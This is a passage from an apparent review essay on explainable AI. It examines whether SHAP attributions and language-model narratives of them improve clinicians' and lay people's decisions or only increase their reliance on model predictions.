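People can make worse decisions when an explanation leads them to accept more of a model's predictions. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right about 85 patients in 100, and a model is right about 80. If an explanation persuades the doctor to accept every prediction, the doctor's accuracy falls to 80%. To find out whether an explanation helps people or only persuades them, researchers have to include wrong predictions in the experiment and count how often people reject them.

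*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect advice. Clinicians who also got explanations were better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect. The review places this study among 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence, but three of the 11 also found problems such as over-reliance.

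The effect of explanations may depend on the clinician. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten sonographers estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They measured trust, reliance and performance separately because clinicians may vary in all three. They also discuss some earlier studies in which explanations helped non-specialists but not specialists, and others in which explanations led to worse treatment choices. They conclude that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood".

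### Attributions rewritten as stories

For a doctor who doesn't know what a SHAP value is, a language model can turn the values into a paragraph about the patient. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six systems that rewrite SHAP values as prose. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system of this kind with two parts, both language models: a Narrator that writes the story and a Grader that judges it.

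People tend to like these explanations. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* showed 12 cardiologists reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey recorded only their opinions and, according to the paper, isn't a clinical validation.

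An explanation may appeal to people partly because it is written as text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP and a simpler attribution method, each as a chart and as text, on members of the public and medical students. People said they understood and trusted the simpler method more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between the simpler method as text and SHAP as a chart, so people may mainly have preferred text.

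*NEURON* (2026) gives its language model reference material to draw on when writing a clinical story. On criteria meant to reflect human judgement, the stories scored 0.807 and the plain SHAP output 0.558. The gap was widest for helping a reader make sense of the prediction, at 0.793 against 0.270. The attributes mentioned in the stories accounted for about 94% of the total SHAP credit. This figure measures only agreement with SHAP, so the medical reasons in a story could still be wrong.

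Experiments on decisions are less encouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide. *Quality Without Usefulness* concludes that stories made from SHAP scores act as cues to trust the model instead of helping with the decision. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports a study in which family doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions, some with the help of a language model's explanations. It says adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

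*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only a model's answers got 48.5% right, and people who also saw a language model's reasons got 72.5%. The model itself was right 60% of the time. With the reasons, people accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its mistakes, which gives

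0.60 × 89.2% + 0.40 × 47.5% = 72.5%

This is more than the 60% that people would have scored by accepting every answer. These explanations were arguments about the question, not rewritten attributions. Readers had the question in front of them and could check each step.

A story made from SHAP scores is harder to check. For the loan applicant who lost points for using 80% of the available credit, a language model might write that heavy use of credit suggests trouble paying the bills. Only the heavy use of credit comes from the scorecard. The language model added the trouble paying bills from what it has read about borrowers, and it may well be true of many of them. But the scorecard would deduct the same points if this applicant's credit use had risen only because another lender cut the limit, so the story gives a reason for the deduction that plays no part in the scorecard.

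Rewording can also introduce mistakes. In the warehouse that weighs crates on their pallets, SHAP gives a heavy pallet a score of −1. A language model could easily reword this as "heavy pallets tend to carry lighter crates", which is false. The score is correct as part of a subtraction, but it doesn't show which crates heavy pallets carry.

Rewording alone therefore doesn't turn a quasi-explanation into a deep one. It supplies vocabulary, and perhaps a plausible reason, but doesn't show that the reason is true or that the model's behaviour fits it. Reference material like NEURON's can help show that the reason is true. To find out whether the model's behaviour fits, someone has to change the relevant condition and see whether the prediction changes as the reason implies. People are unlikely to do this unprompted. One participant who saw Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts built a story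 from them about an educated, married, full-time worker with a high income, and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

### Support for the earlier claims

These experiments best support Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to match the test to the claim. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had tested only forward simulation, they could have declared the two-attribute model interpretable and never learned that its visible weights made people worse at correcting a mistake. The results also support Michie's demand that an explanation improve people's performance more than they support the 2020 definition of "explained", which relies on expert acceptance. Cardiologists could approve and data scientists could feel confident without knowing what the scores meant.

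Kovalerchuk and colleagues were right that many explanations in common use do little to help their readers, including some who know machine learning. There is less support for their view that foreign terms are to blame. People made mistakes with explanations that used familiar terms, such as bathrooms and dollars, as well as with SHAP values, so foreign terms can't be the whole problem.

None of these experiments tests their main claim, that experts need deep explanations. A fair test would give doctors the same predictions, some of them wrong, with either a SHAP chart or a medical reason that the model's behaviour is known to fit, and count their correct decisions. The LSAT experiment comes closest, because its explanations gave reasons that readers could check. But unlike most patient records, an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it.
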